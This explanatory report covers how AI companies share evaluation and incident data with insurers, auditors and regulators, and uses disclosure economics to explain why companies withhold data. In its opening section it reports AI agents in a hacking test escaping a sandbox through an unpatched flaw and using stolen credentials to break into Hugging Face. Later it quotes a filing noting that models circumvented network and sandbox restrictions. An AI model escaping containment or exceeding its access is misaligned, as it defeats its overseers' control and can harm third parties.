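# Sharing AI safety evaluation and incident data with insurers, auditors and regulators

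## Who asks AI companies for risk data, and what they ask for

AI companies test their systems before release, monitor them afterwards and record what goes wrong. The tests produce evaluation data, which include the results, transcripts and methods used to assess what a system can do and how it behaves. Incident data are records of harm, near misses and unauthorised behaviour, including logs and root-cause analyses. Much of this material stays inside the company, but insurers, auditors and regulators have professional reasons to want it. An insurer may have to pay for the damage, an auditor has to check what the company says about its own safety, and a regulator has to supervise the company and enforce the law against it. They are called risk holders here because each bears, checks or supervises a risk that the company knows more about than they do. Economists call this gap information asymmetry.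 Sharing data reduces it but creates new risks for the company, because the data may leak, help a competitor or be used in a lawsuit.

Insurers, auditors and regulators can all want the same incident records. In July 2026, for example, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, written for insurers, reports that the agents escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain the test, through an unpatched flaw and then used stolen login credentials to reach the open internet. A log of the incident would show what the agents did and which safeguards failed to stop them. An insurer would use it to judge how likely a repeat is and what it would cost. An auditor would compare it with the company's own description of its safeguards. In October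 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

### Insurers

Under an insurance policy, the customer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to a maximum, the limit. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price.

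Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give a schematic formula for the price. (Trout works for a company that sells AI cover.)

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The other factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the customer's line of business, and the chance that one fault affects many customers at once. In an invented example, an incident costs $500,000 and happens once in every 10 million tasks, and the customer's agents perform 2 million tasks a year. The expected loss is then $100,000 a year. If the adjusting factors are all 1 and the profit margin is 20%, the premium is $125,000.

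In older lines of business, insurers can estimate the severity and probability of losses from past claims. AI has few past claims, and the systems change so fast that old claims soon become unreliable. Trout and colleagues therefore propose estimating severity partly from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system, and probability from tests under ordinary working conditions. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, in a June 2026 report quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, judged that current methods of testing AI "were not designed for underwriting" and do not suit it. Benchmarks measure how a model performs under controlled conditions, whereas losses arise once customers are using it. If Gallagher Re is right, insurers need incident data more than test scores, and companies have more reason to guard their incident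 data.

An insurer without good data faces adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose one developer has an expected loss of $100,000 a year and another has an expected loss of $300,000. An insurer that cannot tell which is which has to base both premiums on the average, $200,000. The safer developer leaves because this is too expensive, and the insurer then collects a premium based on $200,000 against an expected loss of $300,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes the same process among users of AI agents.

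Moral hazard arises after the sale, when customers may take less care because someone else pays for the loss. In the same paper's analysis, full cover weakens the AI provider's reason to invest in safety, and insured users may use agents where mistakes cost more. One remedy is coinsurance, which leaves part of each loss with the customer. Another is to charge careless customers more, but the insurer must be able to tell which customers are careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges that insurers who cannot price a particular company's technological risk lose a critical tool against moral hazard. Insurers therefore need more than a single questionnaire at the start of the policy.

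Many insurers carry AI risk without having asked about it. Trout and colleagues find that most of the exposure is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither name AI losses nor exclude them. An insurer that notices this can demand data, or it can write an exclusion, which requires no one else's cooperation. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for US general liability policies by mid-2026, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

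In return for data, an insurer can offer cover, a lower premium and some credibility. Hindustan Times notes that even a policy far smaller than the possible loss shows investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and risked money on it. The insurer cannot force an applicant to share data, but it can refuse cover or charge more, and it gains more leverage over the customer once the policy is signed. Underwriters now ask for model cards, bias tests and evaluation results. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains how such answers can become warranties, which are promises that an insurer may later use to deny a claim.

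### Auditors and regulators

An auditor has to be right about one company, while an insurer can tolerate some error about each customer if the errors average out over many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous outside verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. Besides access to the AI system itself, the auditor may need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, because a system can pass its tests even when the organisation ignores warnings.

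An auditor provides a conclusion that people can rely on without seeing the evidence. An insurer can use it to tell good risks from bad ones, and Brundage and colleagues add that a favourable audit could help clear a company in a lawsuit. However, a private auditor's access rights normally come from its contract. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the gap against the company (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditing standards already provide. This threat is weaker if the company can hire a more lenient auditor the next year, and they note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring trouble in other industries.

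Regulators can compel AI companies to hand over risk data. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also intends to make senior executives testify under oath, and it can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. In exchange for data, regulators can mainly offer leniency. Brundage and colleagues describe safe harbours that can reduce the penalty for a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it.

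The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues point out that much of this information will be available only to the authorities. A company's insurer therefore still has to request the information itself.

### From system cards to model weights

The table sets out the main kinds of data, roughly from the least sensitive to the most.

| Kind of data | What it reveals about risk | What a leak would do |
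|---|---|---|
| Published system cards (the developer's public description of a system's properties and risks) | What the developer claims to have tested and found | Nothing further, since they are public |
| Evaluation scores | How a system performs on a given test, compared with other systems or earlier versions | Show rivals and critics where the system is weak |
| Raw transcripts of tests | What the system did step by step, and whether the score is a fair summary | Spread working attacks or dangerous technical content, and sometimes personal data |
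| Incident and near-miss records | How safeguards fail in practice, and why | Supply evidence for lawsuits, damage the company's reputation, and point attackers to unrepaired faults |
| Internal risk assessments | Which dangers the company knew of, and which it accepted | Show in court what the company knew and when, and give attackers a list of weak points |
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and training code | How the system behaves with its safeguards removed, and how it works inside | Hand over the product itself, to people who could strip out its safeguards |

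The order is rough because sensitivity depends on content. Publishing a transcript of a successful attack on a bank's software would do much more harm than publishing one of a chatbot misquoting a refund policy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses broader classes. It rates incident records as medium to high in sensitivity and puts evaluation results and system logs in the highest class, along with model weights, on the grounds that leaked tests of dangerous capabilities could enable catastrophic harm.

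The same paper also describes what an auditor loses when a company withholds each class of information. Without interviews and incident records, the auditor can confirm that a control exists on paper and is sensibly designed, but not whether it works. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found systematic failure to follow documented procedures. Public risk disclosures have a similar limit. Anthropic's IPO filing, as quoted by Bloomberg Law, discloses that models have been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". An insurer can learn from this that the risk exists, but not its frequency or cost, which the pricing formula requires.

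A risk holder may not need to ask for everything. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, ties the degree of access to the question being asked. Inputs and outputs alone (black-box access) may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully, but an evaluator may need far more to judge what a criminal could do with a stolen model. Trout and colleagues' list for underwriters includes test logs, incident logs and procedures for reporting near misses, but not model weights.

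### Why companies hold data back

"Confidential" can cover several worries that need different protections. The most familiar is competition. A trade secret, such as a training method, is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Brundage and colleagues note that companies may also fear information spillovers when several of them share an auditor.

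Sharing risk data also raises a security concern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, plans to develop safety materials for circulation that *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes as "too sensitive to release publicly", because the information could itself do harm. A confidentiality agreement is a reasonable way to address a company's fear of competitors, but it helps less here because it doesn't bind a thief who breaks into the auditor's computers.

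Sharing risk data can affect the privacy of the company's customers and other people in the data. NTIA gives the example of testing a lending system for discrimination, which might require personal data about loan applicants. The evaluator can often collect less personal data, or obscure names and identifying details before storing the records.

A root-cause analysis written to prevent the next accident can also be used in court by someone injured in the last one, and a private promise of confidentiality does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to produce it. Legal privilege, the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers or material prepared for litigation, protects some such documents. Insurers may be reluctant to press for candour because they pay for lawsuits too, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped their customers hide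 damaging information.

Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, and it is the hardest motive to deal with because a company can claim any of the better reasons instead. For example, if a company says a report is too dangerous to show, outsiders usually cannot check this without seeing the report.

Information about an AI system's risks can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer discovers that a certain pattern of requests defeats its safety filter in 3 attempts out of 100. The finding has commercial value while it stays secret, because a rival would save money by knowing it. A hospital about to install the system has an equally good reason to want it. Information can qualify as a trade secret whether or not it is reassuring. A company doesn't necessarily lose the secret by showing it to an auditor under strict terms, since it is still taking reasonable steps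 to protect it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers in this way. Trade secret status therefore affects the terms of access, but it doesn't determine whether a risk holder should have access at all.

### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates information sharing from incident reporting, which discussions of AI incidents often treat as the same thing. Information sharing is continuous, generally takes place before anything has gone wrong, and runs in several directions among developers, researchers and governments. It depends on trust, and participants stop sharing if they expect a penalty, a competitive loss or a lawsuit. Incident reporting begins with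 a specific event that meets a defined threshold. The company reports to a designated authority, usually because the law requires it. Incident response, the work of containing the damage, is a third activity. The FTC's subpoenas are neither sharing nor reporting, since the agency chose the questions and did not need the companies' consent.

The brief recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will rationally share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. Reporting thresholds should be specific, since broad ones make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. On this view, near misses mostly belong in the voluntary channel.

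The Forum has such a channel. In March 2025, its member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but the brief does not name any. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier called the details of implementation and use unclear. Only member firms have taken part in the pilot so far, with other developers and possibly governments to follow, so it has done little to help an insurer or auditor assess one of those firms.

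Trout and colleagues disagree with the Forum about near misses. They doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share the ones that could hurt their reputations, and conclude that some disclosure will have to be mandatory. Both sides have a stake, since the Forum's members would have to report and insurers would gain from the data. But the Forum itself says sharing fails because companies fear penalties, rivals and lawsuits. Those fears apply most strongly to the near misses that look worst, and the Forum's brief offers no evidence that companies volunteer those.

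## How a company weighs showing its data against keeping it

Adverse selection gives a safe company a reason to show its data, since otherwise it pays the same premium as a risky one. The economic theory of voluntary disclosure, which dates from the early 1980s, covers when a company will disclose and what outsiders should conclude if it doesn't.

### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Only the seller knows the number. He may label a box vaguely or leave it blank, but he may not lie. If he labels a box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a blank box is empty. Any seller whose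 box isn't empty therefore discloses the number, and Grossman proves that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but not falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than to disclose everything.

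Both proofs need strong assumptions. Grossman's seller makes statements that anyone can verify at no cost. Milgrom's buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which an insurer can rarely do with an AI developer. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only some of the data, and the seller reports the most favourable pieces. An underwriter who can read only five of a developer's forty test reports would therefore see the best five. She should assume that the other thirty-five are no better than the worst of those five, but she can do this only if she knows they exist.

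### A worked example with a cost of disclosure

Suppose AI companies' expected yearly losses are spread evenly from $2 million to $10 million. Each company knows its own figure, while the insurer knows only the range. Every company buys full cover, and the insurer charges the loss it expects given what it knows, with no profit margin. A company can prove its figure or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

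If all the companies stay silent, each pays a premium equal to the average expected loss, $6 million. If disclosure is free, every company with an expected loss below $6 million gains by proving it. The remaining silent companies then have an average expected loss of $8 million, so those between $6 million and $8 million gain by disclosing too. The premium for silent companies rises to $9 million, then to $9.5 million, and so on until the only companies still silent are those with an expected loss of $10 million, which have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

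Robert Verrecchia's model of 1983 adds a cost of disclosure, such as the price of having the data checked or the business lost to a rival who learns from them. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, teaches a simplified version at Stanford in which the cost is the same for every company. Call the cost c, in millions of dollars, and let t be the expected loss of the company that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Safer companies disclose and riskier ones do not, so the silent companies range from t to 10 and their average loss is (t + 10) ÷ 2. The indifferent company pays the same either way:

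t + c = (t + 10) ÷ 2

Multiplying by two gives 2t + 2c = t + 10, and therefore t = 10 − 2c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Indifferent company's expected loss (t) | Share that disclose | Premium for the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10m | All | None silent |
| $1m | $8m | Three quarters | $9m |
| $2m | $6m | Half | $8m |
| $3m | $4m | One quarter | $7m |
| $4m or more | None | None | $6m |

If disclosure costs $4 million, even the safest company has no reason to disclose. It would pay that plus a $2 million premium, the same $6 million it would pay if it kept its data private.

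Some companies disclose even though they would be better off if nobody did. If disclosure costs $1 million, a company with an expected loss of $7 million pays $8 million in total. It would have paid $6 million if every company had stayed silent, but because the safer companies have disclosed, staying silent would now cost it $9 million. Premiums still average $6 million across all companies because total losses have not changed, so the spending on disclosure is an added expense. Smith notes that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. He adds that society may see disclosure differently if its cost comes from helping competitors. A rival that learns from a developer's safety tests may build a safer product.

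The data also have to be reliable enough to change the premium. Suppose a test is so unreliable that the insurer moves its estimate only halfway from the $6 million average to the figure the test suggests. Its estimates then range from $4 million to $8 million. Only half the companies disclose if disclosing costs $1 million, and none do if it costs $2 million. *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) credits Verrecchia with the general result that companies disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. Gallagher Re's complaint that AI tests do not suit underwriting is therefore also a reason for companies not to share the results.

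### When outsiders cannot tell what the company knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer economists draw from it is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager with none usually can't prove it. Silence may then mean either bad news or no news, so a company that withholds bad news can be mistaken for one with no news.

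The insurance example shows how much this is worth. Let disclosure be free again, but suppose that a proportion p of companies have no data about their own risk and therefore an average expected loss of $6 million. If q is the share of informed companies that stay silent, and m is their average loss, the premium for silence is:

[p × 6 + (1 − p) × q × m] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × q]

In an example with 36 companies, 4 have no data, so p is one ninth, and their expected losses average $6 million. Of the 32 informed companies, the 8 with expected losses above $8 million stay silent, and their average is $9 million. Expected losses for the 12 silent companies total 4 × 6 + 8 × 9 = $96 million, or $8 million each. This is an equilibrium because an informed company below $8 million saves money by disclosing and one above it saves money by staying silent. The riskiest company pays $8 million instead of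 $10 million, and the four companies without data each pay $2 million more than their average expected loss.

A company can hide bad data more easily when more companies have no data at all. If 36% have none, the premium for a company that discloses nothing falls to $7 million, and every company that has data and a higher expected loss than that keeps quiet. Tests that are sometimes inconclusive have a similar effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces a good result but says nothing about a bad one, so that buyers mistake the bad result for an inconclusive one.

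Smith doubts that this explanation fits every kind of information, and asks how a firm could have nothing worthwhile to say about its own earnings. Similarly, a leading AI developer could not plausibly claim to have no evaluation data, but it could plausibly say it had not run a particular test or recorded a near miss, and an insurer would find that hard to check.

### Unverifiable data, small policies and self-insurance

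If the insurer cannot verify the data, it cannot tell a safe company's figures from a risky company's false ones, which leads to adverse selection. Grossman's remedy is a promise tied to something that both sides can observe later. For example, a lawyer who cannot easily prove his skill to a client can offer to charge $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. Similarly, an AI developer could accept a large deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer does. The deductible would cost a safe company less than a risky one. This works poorly for catastrophes, because a company that would go bankrupt in one gives up little by promising to bear a loss it could never pay.

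The example also assumed full cover. Available policies may cover only a small part of a developer's exposure, and a smaller policy reduces the saving from disclosure while the cost may stay the same. If the policy pays a share s of every loss, the premium is s times the expected loss, and the indifferent company is at t = 10 − 2c ÷ s. When disclosure costs $1 million, three quarters of companies disclose with full cover, half disclose if the policy pays half of each loss, and none disclose if it pays a quarter. Disclosure can have other rewards, such as credibility with investors, which are subtracted from c. A developer that shares sensitive records for the sake of a small policy is probably doing it for such rewards.

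Companies can also insure themselves by setting aside money to cover losses. A self-insured company bears its own expected loss and the cost of tying up the money, but it reveals nothing. If tying up the money costs less than disclosure, every company that would otherwise have disclosed does better to self-insure. Suppose tying up the money costs $0.5 million and disclosure costs $1 million. Companies with expected losses below $9 million then insure themselves, so the insurer never sees a good record and is left with the riskiest eighth at a premium of $9.5 million. Rich developers can self-insure most easily, unless a customer or a law requires them to buy cover.

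A fixed cost of disclosure is also unrealistic, which Smith reports is a common criticism of Verrecchia's model. A bad incident record can bring lawsuits and lost customers that a clean one does not. If the cost is zero for the safest company and rises by $0.5 million for each extra $1 million of expected loss, the riskiest would pay $4 million to disclose. The indifferent company satisfies t + (t − 2) ÷ 2 = (t + 10) ÷ 2, which gives t = 6. The safer half of the companies disclose because clean records cost little to show, whereas none would disclose at a fixed cost of $4 million. The insurer can still price the silent group correctly as a group, but it learns least about the companies whose failures it could learn the most from.

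Disclosing good news can also hurt a company. Smith distinguishes news that is good for one firm alone from news that is also good for its competitors. A developer that proves its safeguards work loses nothing to rivals if the proof doesn't help them copy the safeguards. But if the test results show how the safeguards work, rivals benefit, and the developer has a reason to keep even an excellent result private. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) models the possibility that the competitive harm from disclosure depends on how much the firm knows that outsiders don't. This seems likely for new AI capabilities, since a finding that would surprise an insurer would often surprise competitors too.

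### Reasons not to run a test

A company chooses whether to run a test, and it may choose differently if it might have to share the result. The discussion so far has left out this choice by treating companies as either having data or not.

In the earlier case, one company in nine has no data, and a company that discloses nothing pays a premium of $8 million. If a company does not yet know its own risk and can test in private, it has a 75% chance of finding an expected loss below $8 million. It then discloses the result and pays $5 million on average. Otherwise it hides the result and pays $8 million. Its average premium is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = $5.75 million, compared with $8 million without a test, so the right to hide a bad result makes testing attractive.

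Now suppose the company must give the insurer every result, and the insurer charges untested companies the $6 million average. Testing no longer lowers the expected premium, because the premiums after good and bad results also average $6 million. If the test costs $0.2 million, the company's expected loss from testing is that amount. If a result above $8 million, which has a one-in-four chance, would also bring $2 million in legal costs, the expected loss from testing rises to $0.7 million. A company that already suspects its expected loss is $9 million has a much stronger reason to avoid the test, since confirming the suspicion would raise its premium by $3 million.

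An insurer that can see which companies have tested can treat a missing test as a bad sign and charge untested companies more than the average price. Companies that expect good results will then test to avoid the higher price, and unravelling starts again, this time over the decision to test. It stalls if companies have believable excuses for not testing, such as that no accepted test exists or that testing would have delayed a release. A duty to share results can therefore reduce the number of tests unless companies also have a duty to test or the insurer charges more to those that haven't tested.

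Premiums are only part of the calculation, because a test may reveal a fault that the company can repair. If the repair cuts expected losses by $1 million, a test costing $0.2 million is worth running even when the insurer sees all the results. A company is most tempted not to test when a fault would be difficult to repair or repairing it would mean withdrawing a profitable product. It is also strongly tempted when it would bear little of the harm itself.

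Grossman warns that under a broad duty to disclose, a seller who can be sued for leaving out any important fact will disclose an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and the buyer then has to pay to interpret it. He still sees a use for such duties when a product has so many possible defects that buyers do not know what to ask. An underwriter new to AI is in much the same position. Grossman also advises "extreme caution" about his case against compulsory disclosure when disclosure is costly, because his theorem then fails.

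### Evidence that companies hide serious incidents

The models predict that companies will disclose mild incidents and hide severe ones. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) tested this in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* They compared attacks from 2010 to 2015 that publicly traded firms disclosed themselves with attacks that the firms withheld and outside sources later discovered. They could not measure the damage directly, so they used the fall in the firm's share price as a proxy.

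After a firm disclosed an attack, its share price fell by 0.3% in the first three days and by about 0.7% over the month. When outsiders exposed an attack that a firm had withheld, the fall over the month was about 3.6%. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers withhold the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclose when investors already see about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. Withholding the news then does less to protect the share price, as Dye's explanation would predict.

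The fivefold difference probably overstates the difference in damage. The study can include only attacks that eventually became public, and outsiders may be more likely to discover the severe ones. Investors may also punish a firm for the concealment itself. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that the market's reaction to a first hacking incident was short-lived and linked it to a surge of investor attention, measured by Google searches. An attack that outsiders expose may attract more attention than one that a firm announces in its own words. The estimate has also changed between versions of the study. An earlier version by Amir and Levi put the fall for withheld attacks at about 2.6%, though the direction of the result was the same.

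In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before news of attacks came out in cases where firms had withheld it. This suggests that at least some managers knew about the attacks, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for their silence. Managers traded less on such information where state law clearly required them to report attacks than where they could use their own judgement. The study supports the finding about concealment, but it does not independently replicate the 3.6% figure because the same researchers were examining a different question.

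Firms are selective about other information too. Smith cites research showing that they often redact confidential passages from the public versions of contracts they file with the US securities regulator, and that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, locations and dates on calls with investors. But he points out that managers often volunteer bad news, and that a 2020 study found they do so more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if the news comes out late. A developer that expects to deal with the same insurer and regulator for years has similar reasons to be candid.

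These studies concern shareholders. An insurer can question a company more closely, because it can ask every applicant directly and may be able to cancel the policy if the answer was false. But an AI near miss that stays inside the developer's systems may leave no trace elsewhere, whereas a cyberattack often leaves stolen data or angry customers that help outsiders discover it. The evidence therefore favours Trout and colleagues' doubt that developers will volunteer their most damaging near misses, although it comes from a different kind of incident and nobody can count the incidents that were never discovered.

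## Insurers of AI developers: what they test and what they cannot see

A developer has more reason to open its records to an insurer for a large policy than for a small one. The biggest AI developers can buy only policies that are small compared with what they might have to pay. The insurers who do test AI systems mostly deal with smaller risks.

### How much cover the largest developers have

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of the insurance broker Aon. According to Dey's summary for Reuters, the figure came from people familiar with the policy, but another person disputed it and said the cover was significantly lower. They all agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits against AI companies. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, so $300 million is best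 treated as an upper estimate. No newer figure for OpenAI appears to be public, nor any figure for Anthropic.

The gap remained a year later. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times in October 2026, cites specialist insurers who put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens of billions of dollars, perhaps the hundreds. These insurers sell AI cover, so they benefit if the danger looks large. But one of them, George Lewin-Smith of the UK insurer Testudo, admits that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover that nobody sells. Munich Re's $50 million limit isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $300 million, because the first is the most one insurer will risk on a policy and the second is one company's total cover, which may combine several policies.

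Anthropic makes a similar admission in the filing for its planned stock market listing. It warns that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. These warnings are weak evidence by themselves, because companies going public have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk. An actual loss is stronger evidence. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors.

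Dey reports that OpenAI has also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and funds to cover its own losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a captive adds nothing to the cover available to anyone else. A developer with a captive may still have to share its data, because captives often pass part of their risk to reinsurers, who could ask for the same records as any other insurer.

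### Cover for businesses that use AI

A hospital or bank that builds a service on a developer's model needs separate cover. According to the broker analysis *Gallagher Re: AI Risks Expose Gaps in Insurance Coverage*, courts and regulators generally hold organisations responsible for what their AI systems produce. Developers' contracts also leave most of the cost with these customers. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A business that pays $60,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property claims, against which OpenAI, Anthropic and others promise to protect customers.

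Specialist policies from Munich Re, Testudo and the Canadian firm Armilla cover problems such as underperforming models, false outputs and claims by third parties. CSIS puts the highest limits on the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. This might be plenty for a retailer's chatbot, but it would be very small compared with the amounts at stake in lawsuits against a leading developer.

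An insurer covering a bank's AI service can test it through the same access the bank has, and can ask how staff check the output. But the bank doesn't have the developer's near-miss records or unpublished evaluations. The insurer may therefore understand the bank well but know little about the underlying model, and a fuller questionnaire to the bank won't help. Only the developer can supply those records, and it is not a party to the policy.

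### From application to price

No single insurer necessarily follows every step below, and insurers disagree on where to start. The Royal Gazette reports that Mr Scarratt, a Gallagher Re executive, asked whether underwriters should estimate losses from past lawsuits or connect to customers' AI systems and stress-test them.

An insurer that tests AI systems must first define what it is covering. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This limits cover to the system the insurer examined, so a customer that switches to a newer model may lose its protection. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out many uses of large language models.

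The insurer then asks for documents. Underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, require applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover, according to CSIS. Documents can reveal risks that tests of a model's answers would miss. For example, the authors who sued Anthropic objected to the use of their books in training, so an underwriter would have needed records of the training data to foresee that loss.

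Hindustan Times reports that insurers often price AI policies by using simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors. For example, Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. Such a tool suits testing because it does one narrow job and its answers can be compared with known outcomes.

An invented example shows how an insurer could use a test result to set a price. A tool checks 100,000 documents a year, and each mistake costs $200. The insurer tries it on 1,000 documents and finds 5 mistakes, a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the tool would make 500 mistakes a year, costing $100,000. But a sample this small is also compatible with a true rate of about 1.16% (the top of the 95% confidence interval), which would mean losses of $232,000. If the insurer tries 10,000 documents and finds 50 mistakes, the rate is still 0.5%, but the top of the interval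 falls to about 0.66%, which would mean losses of $132,000. A cautious insurer could therefore charge much less after the larger test, even though the tool performed no better.

This method is impractical for rare disasters. If a system completes n tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, again at 95% confidence. The earlier pricing example assumed one $500,000 incident in every 10 million tasks and a customer with 2 million tasks a year, which gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the insurer cannot rule out a rate of 3 failures in 10,000 tasks, which would cost this customer $300 million a year. Confirming the assumed rate would take about 30 million tests without a failure. Red teaming finds failures faster, but the insurer then has to estimate how often real users will attack the system in the same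 way. Incident data from millions of real tasks would be more useful, but the developer usually holds that data.

Finally, the insurer sets conditions for cover. The Geneva Association, a think tank for the insurance industry, suggests model audits, outside certification, duties to report problems and restrictions on use. Some insurers are also trying parametric cover, which pays a preset sum when a specified failure occurs. This avoids arguments about the size of the loss, but the insurer still needs to know how often the failure happens.

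### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

According to Global Reinsurance's summary of Gallagher Re's 2026 report, benchmarks have other weaknesses besides their artificial conditions. A model with a high score may still invent facts, decide similar cases differently or fail in ways that are hard to notice. Developers also increasingly tailor models to the tests, which inflates scores and hides differences between systems. A score for one model also cannot show whether many customers would suffer the same failure at once.

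The broker wants evaluators to test systems with real inputs, under attack, and repeatedly as developers update them. It names four things to measure:

- **Hallucination rates**, meaning how often a system presents false information as fact.
- **Consistency**, meaning whether it makes the same decision when the facts are the same.
- **Ways of failing**, since an obvious error may cost less than one that nobody notices for months.
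- **Correlated failure**, meaning whether different deployments fail together.

Correlated failure is measurable in principle. Suppose two products each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are unrelated, both should fail on the same input about once in 10,000 inputs. If this happens 80 times in 10,000, they probably share a weakness, and an insurer that covers both is less diversified than it thought.

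Gallagher Re is also worried about models that outsiders cannot test. Its example is Mythos, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, argues that a model nobody can evaluate independently "cannot be meaningfully priced", so insurers will charge extra for uncertainty.

Independent testing is still possible when a model's release is restricted. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined Mythos and published its findings. An evaluator that insurers and developers both trust could do similar work without giving each insurer a dangerous model. But the Institute evaluation that Pocock cites covered the model's cyber capabilities, not how often it makes costly mistakes in ordinary work. Few insured businesses could use Mythos, so the missing tests matter most to insurers of Anthropic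 and its partners, and to cyber insurers whose customers might be attacked with it.

### Exclusions and silent cover

Most insurers have not tested the AI systems they cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times. Coverage can depend on terms written with people in mind. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check whether an AI error falls under a "professional service", and whether an AI-generated message counts as an "instruction" under a crime insurance policy.

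Silent cover also discourages disclosure. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions, more than 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI. A firm that thinks it is already covered at no extra cost has little reason to share its incident records with the insurer, which might then add an exclusion.

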